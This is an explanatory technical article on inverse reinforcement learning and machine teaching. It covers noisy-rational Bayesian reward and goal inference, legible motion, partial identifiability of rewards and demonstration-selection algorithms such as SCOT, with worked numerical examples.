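# Teaching a reward function to a learner, and behaviour that makes an agent's intentions legible

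## Rewards, decisions and what an observer can infer

A reward function assigns a number to every state of the world or every action. An agent with that reward function tries to maximise the total of those numbers over time. An observer can reason backwards from the agent's behaviour to its reward function. Researchers who study teaching by demonstration ask which examples a teacher should pick so that a learner recovers the right reward function. Those who study legible behaviour ask how an agent should move or plan so that an observer recognises its goal early.

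*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the teaching problem with a person who wants a household robot to make coffee. If the person just makes a cup as efficiently as possible, the robot learns little, because it never sees where the spare supplies are or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate too long. A useful demonstration includes steps like these, which someone making coffee for themselves would skip.

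*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates legible behaviour with a robot that clears a table beside a person. The robot reaches for a green object with a red one nearby. If its hand moves straight towards the green object, the person cannot tell at first which of the two it will grasp. Curving the hand away from the red object makes the path slightly longer but lets the person tell much sooner.

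### Decisions and values

The usual setting for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Adding a reward function R(s) makes the process a problem that can be solved.

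A policy π is a rule that picks an action, or a mix of actions, in each state. Its value in a state is the discounted reward that an agent can expect to collect by starting there and following the policy:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

The action-value Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

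Suppose an agent can reach a cup worth 10 points in one step down a short corridor or three steps down a long one, with no other rewards and γ = 0.9. Entering the short corridor has an action-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and entering the long one has 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest action-value in every state, so here it takes the short corridor.

Real tasks have too many states to list a reward for each. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) therefore defines the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The vector φ(s) describes the state, and the weights w determine how much each feature counts. In the paper's driving example, the features include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is also a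 weighted sum, w · μ, where μ contains the expected discounted sum of each feature's values under that policy.

Hand-picked weights can rank a dangerous driver above a safe one. Suppose the middle lane has a weight of 0.3 and a collision has a weight of −1. A driver with expected counts of 8 for the middle lane and 0.5 for collisions scores 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, while a driver with counts of 5 and 0 scores 1.5. The driver who crashes ranks higher unless the collision weight is −1.8 or lower. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they doubted that they could write down a specific reward function for driving well, so they proposed learning one from demonstrations.

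### Running the model backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to be optimal or nearly so. In the 1998 definition by Stuart Russell that Ramachandran and Amir quote, the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Abbeel and Ng point out that copying a path is useless on a highway because the traffic differs every time, whereas a learner that has the reward can work out a new policy for new traffic. Even perfect data may not determine the reward, since many rewards can fit the same policy, as Ng and Russell noted in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

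People also make mistakes, and an observer who assumed perfect choice would have to rule out the true reward after a single slip. The common remedy is a noisy-rational choice rule, also known as Boltzmann or softmax choice:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summing over all available actions a′

The probability of an action thus grows exponentially with its value. The rationality parameter β sets how closely the agent follows its best action. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β goes to infinity it always picks the best action. Ramachandran and Amir write α for this parameter, while Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, divide the value by λ, which equals 1/β.

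The observer calculates the probability of a whole demonstration by multiplying the probabilities of its individual actions. This is valid only if the agent's policy stays fixed while the observer watches. Ramachandran and Amir state this assumption and also exclude agents that sometimes act at random to explore. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) likewise notes that the choice rule describes an inability to optimise the true reward and is not a model of learning. The choice rule alone is therefore not enough for an observer watching a beginner.

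Bayes' rule then turns the choice rule into an inference. The observer starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under that reward:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The smallest useful example has two actions, left and right, and two candidate rewards, L and R. Under L, going left has value 1 and going right has value 0. Under R, the values are swapped. Suppose β is 2 and the observer thinks L and R are equally likely.

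The agent goes left. The probability of that is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, under L and 1 / (e² + 1), or about 0.12, under R. Because the prior was even, the observer now gives L a probability of about 88 percent, or odds of 7.39 to 1. If the agent goes left again in the same situation, the odds multiply by 7.39 again to reach 54.6 to 1, and the probability of L rises to about 98 percent. If it goes right instead, the observer returns to even odds.

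How fast this goes depends on β:

| Rationality parameter | Belief in L after one left action | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

One action from an agent with β = 2 carries as much evidence as two from an agent with β = 1. The prior also matters. An observer who began at 10 percent for L would reach only 45 percent after the first left action and 86 percent after the second. An action that is equally probable under both rewards doesn't change the observer's beliefs, however rational the agent is. Teachers and readable robots can therefore look for the actions whose probabilities differ most between the true reward and the alternatives.

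### When the observer assumes the wrong rationality

The observer rarely knows the demonstrator's rationality parameter, β. The effect of a wrong guess depends on which rewards the observer considers possible. If rewards can take any size, a wrong guess changes only the scale of the inferred reward. This is because, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, noisy-rational behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward weights. A demonstrator with β = 4 and values of 1 and 0 acts exactly like one with β = 2 and values of 2 and 0. An observer who assumes β = 2 for the first demonstrator will infer a reward twice as large as the true one, and further demonstrations will not correct the error. The error does not affect the choice of optimal actions, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

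When the candidates are a short fixed list, the observer cannot rescale the rewards to offset a wrong β, so the error distorts its confidence. If an agent's true β is 0.5 but the observer assumes 2, then after two left actions the observer is 98 percent sure of L, when it should be 73 percent sure. Assuming too low a β makes the observer underconfident, which more data can correct. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar results from small grid worlds. The experiments varied β, used demonstrators ranging from random to optimal, and gave the learner 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. Guessing slightly too low appeared safer than guessing too high, though the effect also depended on the number of demonstrations.

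β need not be a single constant either. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's outputs and a program infers a reward from their choices. The usual practice there is one fixed β for all the comparisons. The paper proposes altering it, so that judgements more likely to reflect a bias count for less.

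### Goals as a special kind of reward

Recognising an agent's goal is the same inference, restricted to one candidate reward for each goal the agent might have. A simple reward of this kind is negative for every step until the agent reaches the goal and zero afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal problem as the case where the unknown reward parameter encodes a particular goal state.

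Suppose a robot's hand is on a line with an object at each end, and the robot loses one point per step. A step towards the wrong object loses two points more than a step towards the right one, because the hand must also come back. With β = 1, β times this difference is 2, as in the example above, so the first step again raises the observer's probability for the object being approached from 50 to 88 percent, and a second step in the same direction raises it to 98 percent. If the hand first moves straight forward, the observer learns nothing from that step, because it brings the hand no nearer to one object than to the other.

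### Where the observer model comes from

An observer model is the agent's or teacher's model of how someone watching will infer a goal or reward. When the watcher is a person, the formulas above are a psychological hypothesis with a history in infant research. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, proposed that one-year-olds interpret behaviour through a principle of rational action, which holds that actions serve to bring about goals and that an agent will use the most efficient means its situation allows. On their account, infants do this by relating the action, the end state and the physical constraints, all of which they can see or work out, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone.

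Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?* describes the best-known experiment. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed films of the old jump and of a new, straight approach. The infants looked longer at the jump, though it was more familiar, which suggests that they had expected the efficient route. In a control version, the obstacle had stood behind the small circle from the start, so the small circle never needed to jump. Those infants looked equally long at both films.

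Looking time is an indirect measure, and researchers have long argued over how far to trust it. OneNeuro Initiative's *Babies' long looks* (2024) reports an analysis of 20 years of infant studies that supports the technique. Liu and Spelke (2017) still treated the origin of the expectation as an open question, but took it as established that five-year-olds explain actions by assuming that the actor planned for the greatest benefit at the least cost.

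An observer can use the principle to infer a goal from an action, or an action from a goal. Csibra and Gergely (2007) distinguish these inferences in *‘Obsessed with goals’* and argue that each needs assumptions beyond what the observer sees. Dragan and Srinivasa later based their separate definitions of legible and predictable motion on this distinction.

The infant work does not supply a formula. An expectation of the most efficient action corresponds to infinite β and does not specify how much a small detour should count as evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) provided one in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They modelled the observer as having an MDP of the agent's situation, expecting noisy-rational choice, and applying Bayes' rule over goals. They compared the resulting probabilities with people's judgements.

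In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a film of a dot moving through a small maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. When the film paused, they rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall in the middle had a gap. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants lowered their rating of B, because an agent heading for B would have taken the shortcut. In a maze with no gap, they could infer much less from the same path. They judged the movement against the alternatives the agent had passed up, as the choice rule requires.

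Across 99 stimuli, the version in which the agent may occasionally change its goal correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, and a version with a single fixed goal at 0.82. But a crude heuristic, under which the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96, so the high correlation alone is weak evidence for inverse planning. Better evidence comes from a subset of trials in which the latest step fitted goals A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the dot had earlier gone around the gap. The heuristic, which uses only the latest movement, rated the two goals about equally likely.

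The experiments also showed how much depends on which goals an observer considers. When participants saw a whole path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point, the fixed-goal version fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal version reached 0.95. In a third experiment, on predicting future actions, a version that allows subgoals along the way fitted best. All the versions made the same assumption of approximate rationality, so a teacher or robot that gets this assumption right can still misjudge its audience by leaving out a goal the audience has in mind. Baker and colleagues said it was not yet clear whether their results would hold outside such laboratory tasks.

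### Humans and machines on either side

In the mathematics, the actor and the observer can each be a person or a machine, and a machine can also teach a person. Ho and colleagues allow the expert in IRL to be human or artificial. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), the observer is a machine that infers a person's intent from a few demonstrations. It applies the noisy-rational rule to both the person's choice of plan and how cleanly they carry it out, with a separate rationality parameter for each. In the table-clearing case, a person watches a robot, and Dragan and Srinivasa cite evidence that people also extend the principle of rational action to robots.

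The practical difference is how well anyone can know the observer. The designers of a learning program choose its candidate rewards, its prior and its value of β, so a teacher with access to the program can calculate exactly how a demonstration will change the probability it assigns to each reward. When the observer is a person, all three are guesses that only an experiment with people can test.

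## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

Even perfect data can leave a learner with many candidate rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* called this problem degeneracy, and later work calls it partial identifiability.

The behavioural equivalence class (BEC) of a policy is the set of all reward functions under which that policy is optimal. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

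BEC(π) = { w : π is optimal for R(s) = w · φ(s) }

Suppose an optimal demonstrator takes action a in state s. No other action b can then have a higher action-value there, so Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b). Each action-value equals the weights times the expected discounted feature counts μ that follow from the action, which turns the inequality into

w · ( μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) ) ≥ 0

Anyone who knows the environment and the policy can calculate the bracket, so the inequality restricts the possible weights to a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. Every alternative that the demonstrator passed up adds another such constraint. Ng and Russell proved in 2000 that the weights satisfying the constraints for all states and actions are exactly the equivalence class. A demonstration that visits only some states provides only some of the constraints, so it can leave a larger set of possible weights.

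### A grid with six cells

Brown and Niekum's example is a grid with two rows and three columns. The top left cell ends the task, the top middle cell is grey, and the other cells, including the final one, are white. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and γ is 0.9. From the top right corner, the optimal policy goes down, along the bottom row and up to the end, avoiding the grey cell. With w₀ as the weight for white and w₁ as the weight for grey, the two routes are worth:

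Around: w₀ + γw₀ + γ²w₀ + γ³w₀ + γ⁴w₀

Through grey: w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀

The route around is at least as good when (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ ≥ w₁, or 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. The only other constraint that matters is w₀ ≤ 0, because an agent that gained from white cells would put off finishing. If the white weight is −1, any grey weight of −2.539 or lower produces the same policy.

A demonstration from the top right corner establishes both constraints. From the bottom middle cell, the white and grey routes are equally long, so going left shows only that grey is no better than white and that white is not positive. Brown and Niekum report these looser constraints for their less informative demonstration. With white at −1, the looser constraints allow a grey weight of −2. A learner that settled on −2 would go through the grey cell from the top right corner, expecting to lose 3.61 points instead of 4.10. If grey is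 really −4, the learner loses 5.41 points, which is 1.31 more than the teacher would lose. A teacher can prevent this by choosing demonstrations that together establish every necessary constraint.

### Why the all-zero reward survives

If every weight is zero, every inequality above becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true. The agent gains and loses nothing whatever it does, so every action is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that watching the agent in more environments cannot rule out the zero reward.

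They also prove that adding the same constant to every state's reward, like rescaling the reward, never changes the optimal policies in their setting, where the agent acts forever. They treat such rewards as different ways of writing the same incentives. In the six-cell grid, the task ends, so adding a constant can change the optimal policy, although rescaling still doesn't. Adding 2 to every cell's reward would change the reward for white from −1 to +1, and the agent would no longer head for the exit.

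A learner that assumes perfect choice needs a rule for rejecting the zero reward. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. A learner that assumes noisily rational choice needs no such rule. In the earlier example with actions left and right, five left actions in a row have a probability of 53 percent under reward L with β = 2, but 3 percent under the zero reward, which makes both actions equally likely.

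Brown and Niekum state that any non-constant reward in the equivalence class gives the learner zero policy loss. This holds inside the region but can fail on its boundary, where actions can be tied. For example, weights of 0 for white cells and −1 for grey cells satisfy both constraints, but an agent with those weights could wander among the white cells forever. It would then keep losing reward under the weights of a teacher who gives white cells −1.

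### When the surroundings change

As long as the grid stays the same, the learner has no need to know whether grey is −4 or −10. Both rewards prefer three white cells to one grey cell. But suppose the detour grows to six white cells. The total rewards from the top right corner, with white at −1, are then:

| Grey weight | Through grey | Around, three white cells | Around, six white cells |
|---|---|---|---|
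| −4 | −5.41 | −4.10 | −5.70 |
| −10 | −10.81 | −4.10 | −5.70 |

The agent now avoids grey only if grey's weight is below about −4.32, so it takes the shortcut at −4 and goes around at −10. The learner could not have worked out which to do from any demonstration in the old grid. A learner that believes the weight is −4 when it is −10 loses 5.11 points, while one that believes it is −10 when it is −4 loses 0.29.

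Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from people's choices over time. One of their examples is Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data contain little evidence of what people would do under a lower tax. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the old tax and used them to predict behaviour under new ones. Such a prediction can depend on parts of the reward that the old behaviour did not determine. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of estimated a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. It is less exposed to this problem because it recommends routes on roads that people already use, so the learned reward only has to rank those routes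 well, even if it is not the one true reward.

A learned reward can fail as badly when transition probabilities change as when a detour gets longer. Suppose a reward can depend on where an action leads, and an action leads to one of two cells with equal probability. Rewards of 3 and 1 for the two cells average 2, but so do rewards of 100 and −96, so behaviour in that environment cannot distinguish them. In a new environment where the action always leads to the first cell, it is worth 3 under one reward and 100 under the other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that even data revealing every action-value would leave the learned reward free to take any value wherever the transition probabilities change. The result does not apply to rewards that depend only on the current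 state, like those in the grid.

### When the demonstrator's planning is unknown

The discussion so far assumes that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R) = π, and has to infer both p and R from it.

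Any reward can fit any policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. Less trivially, an agent that walks around the grey cell may be a good planner that dislikes grey, or a perverse one that likes grey and reliably picks the worst route. In the example with left and right, an agent with reward R and a β of −2 would go left 88 percent of the time, exactly like an agent with reward L and a β of 2. Watching the agent in more environments may not help, since a perverse planner can pick the worst option in all of them.

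Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show how badly a machine could serve a person whose reward it cannot identify. Regret is the reward that an agent forgoes by not following the best policy. Whatever the machine does on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half of the greatest possible regret under some reward that it cannot rule out.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them. By that measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. Another is that the person greedily collects one point for doing whatever the policy prescribes. Either takes only a little more code than the policy itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes little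 code, so a sensible account of what someone wants is about as simple as its opposite.

These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. The further claim that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture. The main support for it is that a sensible explanation needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But even if the conjecture were false, we still couldn't use simplicity to distinguish a desire from an aversion.

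People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they err, and that these assumptions cannot have been learned from observation alone. One of them could be that others act efficiently, which Gergely and Csibra proposed that infants expect.

### What narrows the set

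The noisy-rational rule is an assumption about planning, and it excludes perverse planners by keeping β at zero or above. It also lets the observer learn from the demonstrator's mistakes. A perfect demonstrator avoids the grey cell every time, whether grey is −4 or −10. An agent with β = 1 that chose only between the two routes in the original grid would take the shortcut 21 percent of the time at −4 and 0.1 percent of the time at −10. With enough repetitions, an observer could tell the two rewards apart. The inference fails if the mistakes come from a systematic bias, because the observer will read repeated errors as preferences.

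Skalse and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data and a known β, noisy-rational behaviour cannot reveal whether the reward has been changed by potential shaping. The averaging problem described above also remains. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 10 for one cell and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The agent gains 9 for entering that cell and loses 10 for leaving it a step later, which is worth 9 at the time of entry. The gain and loss cancel, so the agent's choices stay the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choices depend only on differences between the values of actions, so shifting the value of every action in a state equally does not change behaviour.

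Economists and machine learning researchers both add a constraint on the reward, called a normalisation, to pick one reward from the set that produces the same behaviour (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). This picks the true reward only if the true reward satisfies the constraint.

Asking people to compare pieces of behaviour can remove the ambiguity from shaping. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of all possible path fragments determine the reward for every possible move, if the judge's errors follow the noisy-rational rule. Comparing only whole paths from the start leaves some of the ambiguity. A judge who never erred would reveal less than a noisy one, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart two options are, while perfect answers show only their order. These results assume infinite data and a correct model of the errors, which real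 comparisons do not provide.

Watching behaviour in several environments can distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour in one. For example, a demonstrator's choice at the six-cell detour shows whether grey is above or below −4.32. Amin and Singh consider the extreme case, in which an experimenter can set the transition probabilities at will and watch an optimal agent. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value on a scale from 0 to 1.

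The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, the number is about 27. The method recovers any non-constant reward, up to scale and shift.

Few experimenters have such control. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the experimenter could only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one state was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze had an error of more than 5 points. More mazes can reduce this error, but the method still assumes that the agent acts optimally, so Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still applies. A teacher can also use several environments to teach a reward.

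### Choosing when several rewards remain

Many methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose preparing for the worst case instead. For each possible decision, they find the reward that fits the feedback and would make that decision most costly. They then choose the decision whose greatest possible loss is smallest:

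minimise over x: max Loss(r, x), taken over all rewards r that fit the feedback

Suppose the grey weight in the grid with the six-cell detour is either −4 or −10. Going around loses at most 0.29 points, while cutting through loses up to 5.11, so going around is safer. Under the framework of Skalse and colleagues, we would learn only that the two weights have different best routes. The losses also show that this difference hardly matters if the learner goes around.

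Lazzati and Metelli prove results about estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. If the rewards that fit the feedback give differences in value between m and M, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which is off by at most (M − m)/2. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates the midpoint and this worst-case error from data. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, its answer is off by at most (M − m)/2 + ε and its estimate of the worst-case error is within ε of the true value. The data and computation it needs grow polynomially with the number of states and actions, the length of the task and 1/ε. The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the feedback by some margin.

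In a small simulation, the algorithm had to estimate how strongly a fictional person, Alice, preferred one of two policies for moving along a road. Its feedback was one set of demonstrations, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of paths. Among the rewards that fitted this feedback, the difference between the two policies ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not settle which policy Alice preferred.

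The guarantee also requires that the true reward be among those that fit. An observer with the wrong model of Alice's planning could exclude the true reward from the start, and then both the midpoint and the stated worst-case error could be wrong.

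## Choosing the fewest demonstrations that teach a reward

In machine learning, a learner starts with data and looks for a model. In machine teaching, a teacher starts with the model and looks for the smallest or cheapest set of examples that will lead a known learner to it. Brown and Niekum apply this idea to inverse reinforcement learning. Their teacher knows the true weights w\* and an optimal policy π\* for them, and looks for the set of demonstrations D that solves this problem:

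minimise Cost(D), subject to Loss(w\*, ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D)

The vector ŵ contains the weights that the learner infers from D, and ε is the loss that the teacher will tolerate. The cost is usually the number of demonstrations, though a teacher could count dangerous ones as more expensive. The loss is the policy loss, which measures both policies by the teacher's own weights:

Loss(w\*, ŵ) = w\* · ( μ(π\*) − μ(π̂) )

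Here π̂ is the optimal policy for ŵ, and μ gives each policy's expected discounted feature counts.

The condition concerns behaviour because demonstrations cannot determine the exact reward. In the six-cell grid, for example, no optimal demonstration can distinguish a grey weight of −4 from one of −10, so a teacher trying to convey the exact weight would never finish.

The tolerance ε determines which demonstrations are good enough. If the true reward for grey is −4, a learner that infers −2 after the demonstration from the bottom middle cell loses 1.31 points whenever it starts in the top right corner. If it is equally likely to start in any of the five cells outside the exit, its average loss is 0.26. A teacher with ε = 0.3 could accept that loss, but one with ε = 0 should demonstrate from the top right corner instead.

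Trying every set of demonstrations is rarely practical. Even twenty candidates form more than a million sets, and the teacher would have to run the learner's IRL algorithm on each.

### Shrinking the volume of possible rewards

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, choose demonstrations one at a time. Each demonstration restricts the weights to an intersection of half-spaces. To measure the remaining uncertainty, their algorithm draws random weights from a box and calculates the share that satisfy all the constraints so far. It then adds the demonstration that reduces this share most. In the six-cell grid, with both weights between −1 and 1, the algorithm would start with a demonstration from the top right corner, which leaves 4.9 percent of the box, compared with 12.5 percent for one from the bottom middle cell.

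Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm on four navigation tasks. In one, dark ground carried a larger penalty than light ground, and the robot could take a short dark route or a long light one. The algorithm gave a single demonstration, from a point where the two routes were almost equally good. Taking the long route from there shows how large the penalty for dark ground is, whereas a demonstration from a point where one route was obviously better would fit many different weights. A learner given demonstrations from random starts needed about 16 times as many to do similarly well in two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two.

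They also tried teaching this insight to people. Eighty online participants each taught one of the tasks by choosing where demonstrations should start, and the software drew the optimal path from each point. Half of them read advice to pick starting points where the alternative routes were also good. Of the 40 people with advice, 17 chose an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 5 of the 40 without it. In the task where dark ground was penalised, the average share of weights still possible was 0.54 without advice and 0.30 with it, but the algorithm's own demonstration left only 0.0006. The figures in the paper's table show a statistically significant reduction in uncertainty only for this task, although the text names a different one.

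The volume measure fails when a state has two equally good actions. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on the left or on the right at the same cost. Showing it pass on the left establishes that left is at least as good as right, and showing it pass on the right establishes the reverse. Together they require the two to be exactly equal:

w · ( μ(s, left) − μ(s, right) ) = 0

With three features, the weights that satisfy this equation form a flat plane through the box. A plane has no volume, so the estimate drops to zero and the algorithm stops, even though every reward on the plane may still be possible. Brown and Niekum give an example in which the algorithm reported no remaining uncertainty before showing the learner anything about the relative rewards of red and grey cells. If the teacher picks at random between tied actions, the estimate drops to zero as soon as a demonstration passes through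 a tie, because showing the other action then always reduces the volume most.

Even without ties, it is hard to know when to stop, because the right threshold differs from one MDP to the next. In the six-cell grid, no set of optimal demonstrations can leave less than 4.9 percent of the box, so an algorithm that continues until 1 percent remains would never finish. If it stopped at 15 percent instead, it could accept the poor demonstration from the bottom middle cell. Random sampling also becomes unreliable as the number of features grows.

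### Covering every constraint

Brown and Niekum's Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT) looks for the fewest demonstrations that together establish every constraint defining the teacher's behavioural equivalence class. It does this without using volumes, by treating the task as a set cover problem, where the goal is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are constraints, and each demonstration is the set of constraints it establishes.

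In a small example, a delivery robot crosses cells of road, sand and mud with weights r, s and m, whose true values are −1, −3 and −5. The robot can start at any of four junctions, each with two routes to a depot. The routes are short, so the example omits discounting.

| Start | Route taken | Route passed up | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1 | One road cell to junction 2, then another road cell | One sand cell | 2r − s ≥ 0 |
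| Junction 2 | One road cell | Two road cells | −r ≥ 0 |
| Junction 3 | One sand cell | One mud cell | s − m ≥ 0 |
| Junction 4 | One road cell | One mud cell | r − m ≥ 0 |

SCOT then works as follows:

1. It finds the optimal policy and calculates the expected feature counts that follow from each action. At junction 1, the counts for road, sand and mud are (2, 0, 0) if the robot takes the road and (0, 1, 0) if it crosses the sand.
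2. It subtracts the counts of each rejected action from those of the chosen one. At junction 1 the difference is (2, −1, 0), which gives the constraint 2r − s ≥ 0.
3. It removes redundant constraints by linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. For each constraint, it checks whether the left-hand side could be negative while the others hold. The expression r − m is the sum of the other three left-hand sides, so it cannot be negative and SCOT drops that constraint. But s − m can be negative, for example with weights of −1, −3 and −2, so that constraint stays.
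4. It follows the optimal policy from each start and lists which of the three remaining constraints each trajectory establishes. The trajectory from junction 1 passes through junction 2 and establishes two of them. Those from junctions 2 and 3 establish one each, and the one from junction 4 establishes none.
5. It repeatedly picks the trajectory that establishes the most constraints not yet covered. It picks junction 1 first and then junction 3, which completes the cover.

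Two demonstrations therefore teach the robot's behaviour at all four junctions. A learner that inferred weights of −2, −5 and −30 would still take the teacher's route everywhere, including at junction 4, where it saw no demonstration. SCOT solves for an optimal policy only once and never runs the learner's IRL algorithm.

### How close the greedy choice comes to the minimum

The greedy method, which picks the demonstration that establishes the most new constraints at each step, does not always give the smallest set. Suppose there are six constraints. One demonstration establishes the first three, another the last three, and a third establishes constraints 2 to 5. The greedy method starts with the third because it covers four constraints, and then needs both of the others, although the first two would have been enough.

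Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest teaching set, but that bound, about 63 percent, is for a different problem, in which the teacher can give only a fixed number of demonstrations and wants to cover as many constraints as possible. Feige lists the two problems separately in *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the greedy method covers at least 63 percent as many constraints as the best choice would. In the example above, the greedy method's first two demonstrations cover five of the six constraints, or 83 percent.

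When the teacher has to cover every constraint, the greedy method's number of demonstrations is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. *An analysis of the greedy algorithm for the submodular set covering problem*, the 1982 paper by Laurence Wolsey that Brown and Niekum cite, proved that this factor is at most 1 + ln Q, according to *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024). In set cover, Q is the number of items to cover, which here are the constraints. For 100 constraints, the greedy method might therefore use up to 5.6 times the minimum number of demonstrations. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a substantially better ratio for set cover in general, unless P = NP.

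In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) studied a learner that copies a policy without inferring a reward. They proved that finding its smallest teaching set is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always find it unless P = NP. But the worst case may be rare, since their greedy method found a smallest set at all 12 sizes they tried in a family of artificial problems with a known minimum. In another of their examples, the learner has to pick the most valuable diamond on a board with six slots, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. Two demonstrations are enough to teach this rule for all 15,624 possible boards, because the learner describes each choice by just two features.

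SCOT can also give more demonstrations than a particular learner needs. It ensures that any learner that satisfies the constraints ends up in the right equivalence class, apart from ties on the boundary. The formal problem requires only that one known learner behave well. If that learner guessed −4 for grey after the demonstration from the bottom middle cell, it would already have no policy loss.

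### Results on random grids

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, meaning one state and the action that the teacher takes there. The learner used Bayesian IRL with a rationality parameter β of 100, so it treated the demonstrations as almost perfect. The volume method's results depend on how many random weights it samples:

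| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| SCOT without pruning | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
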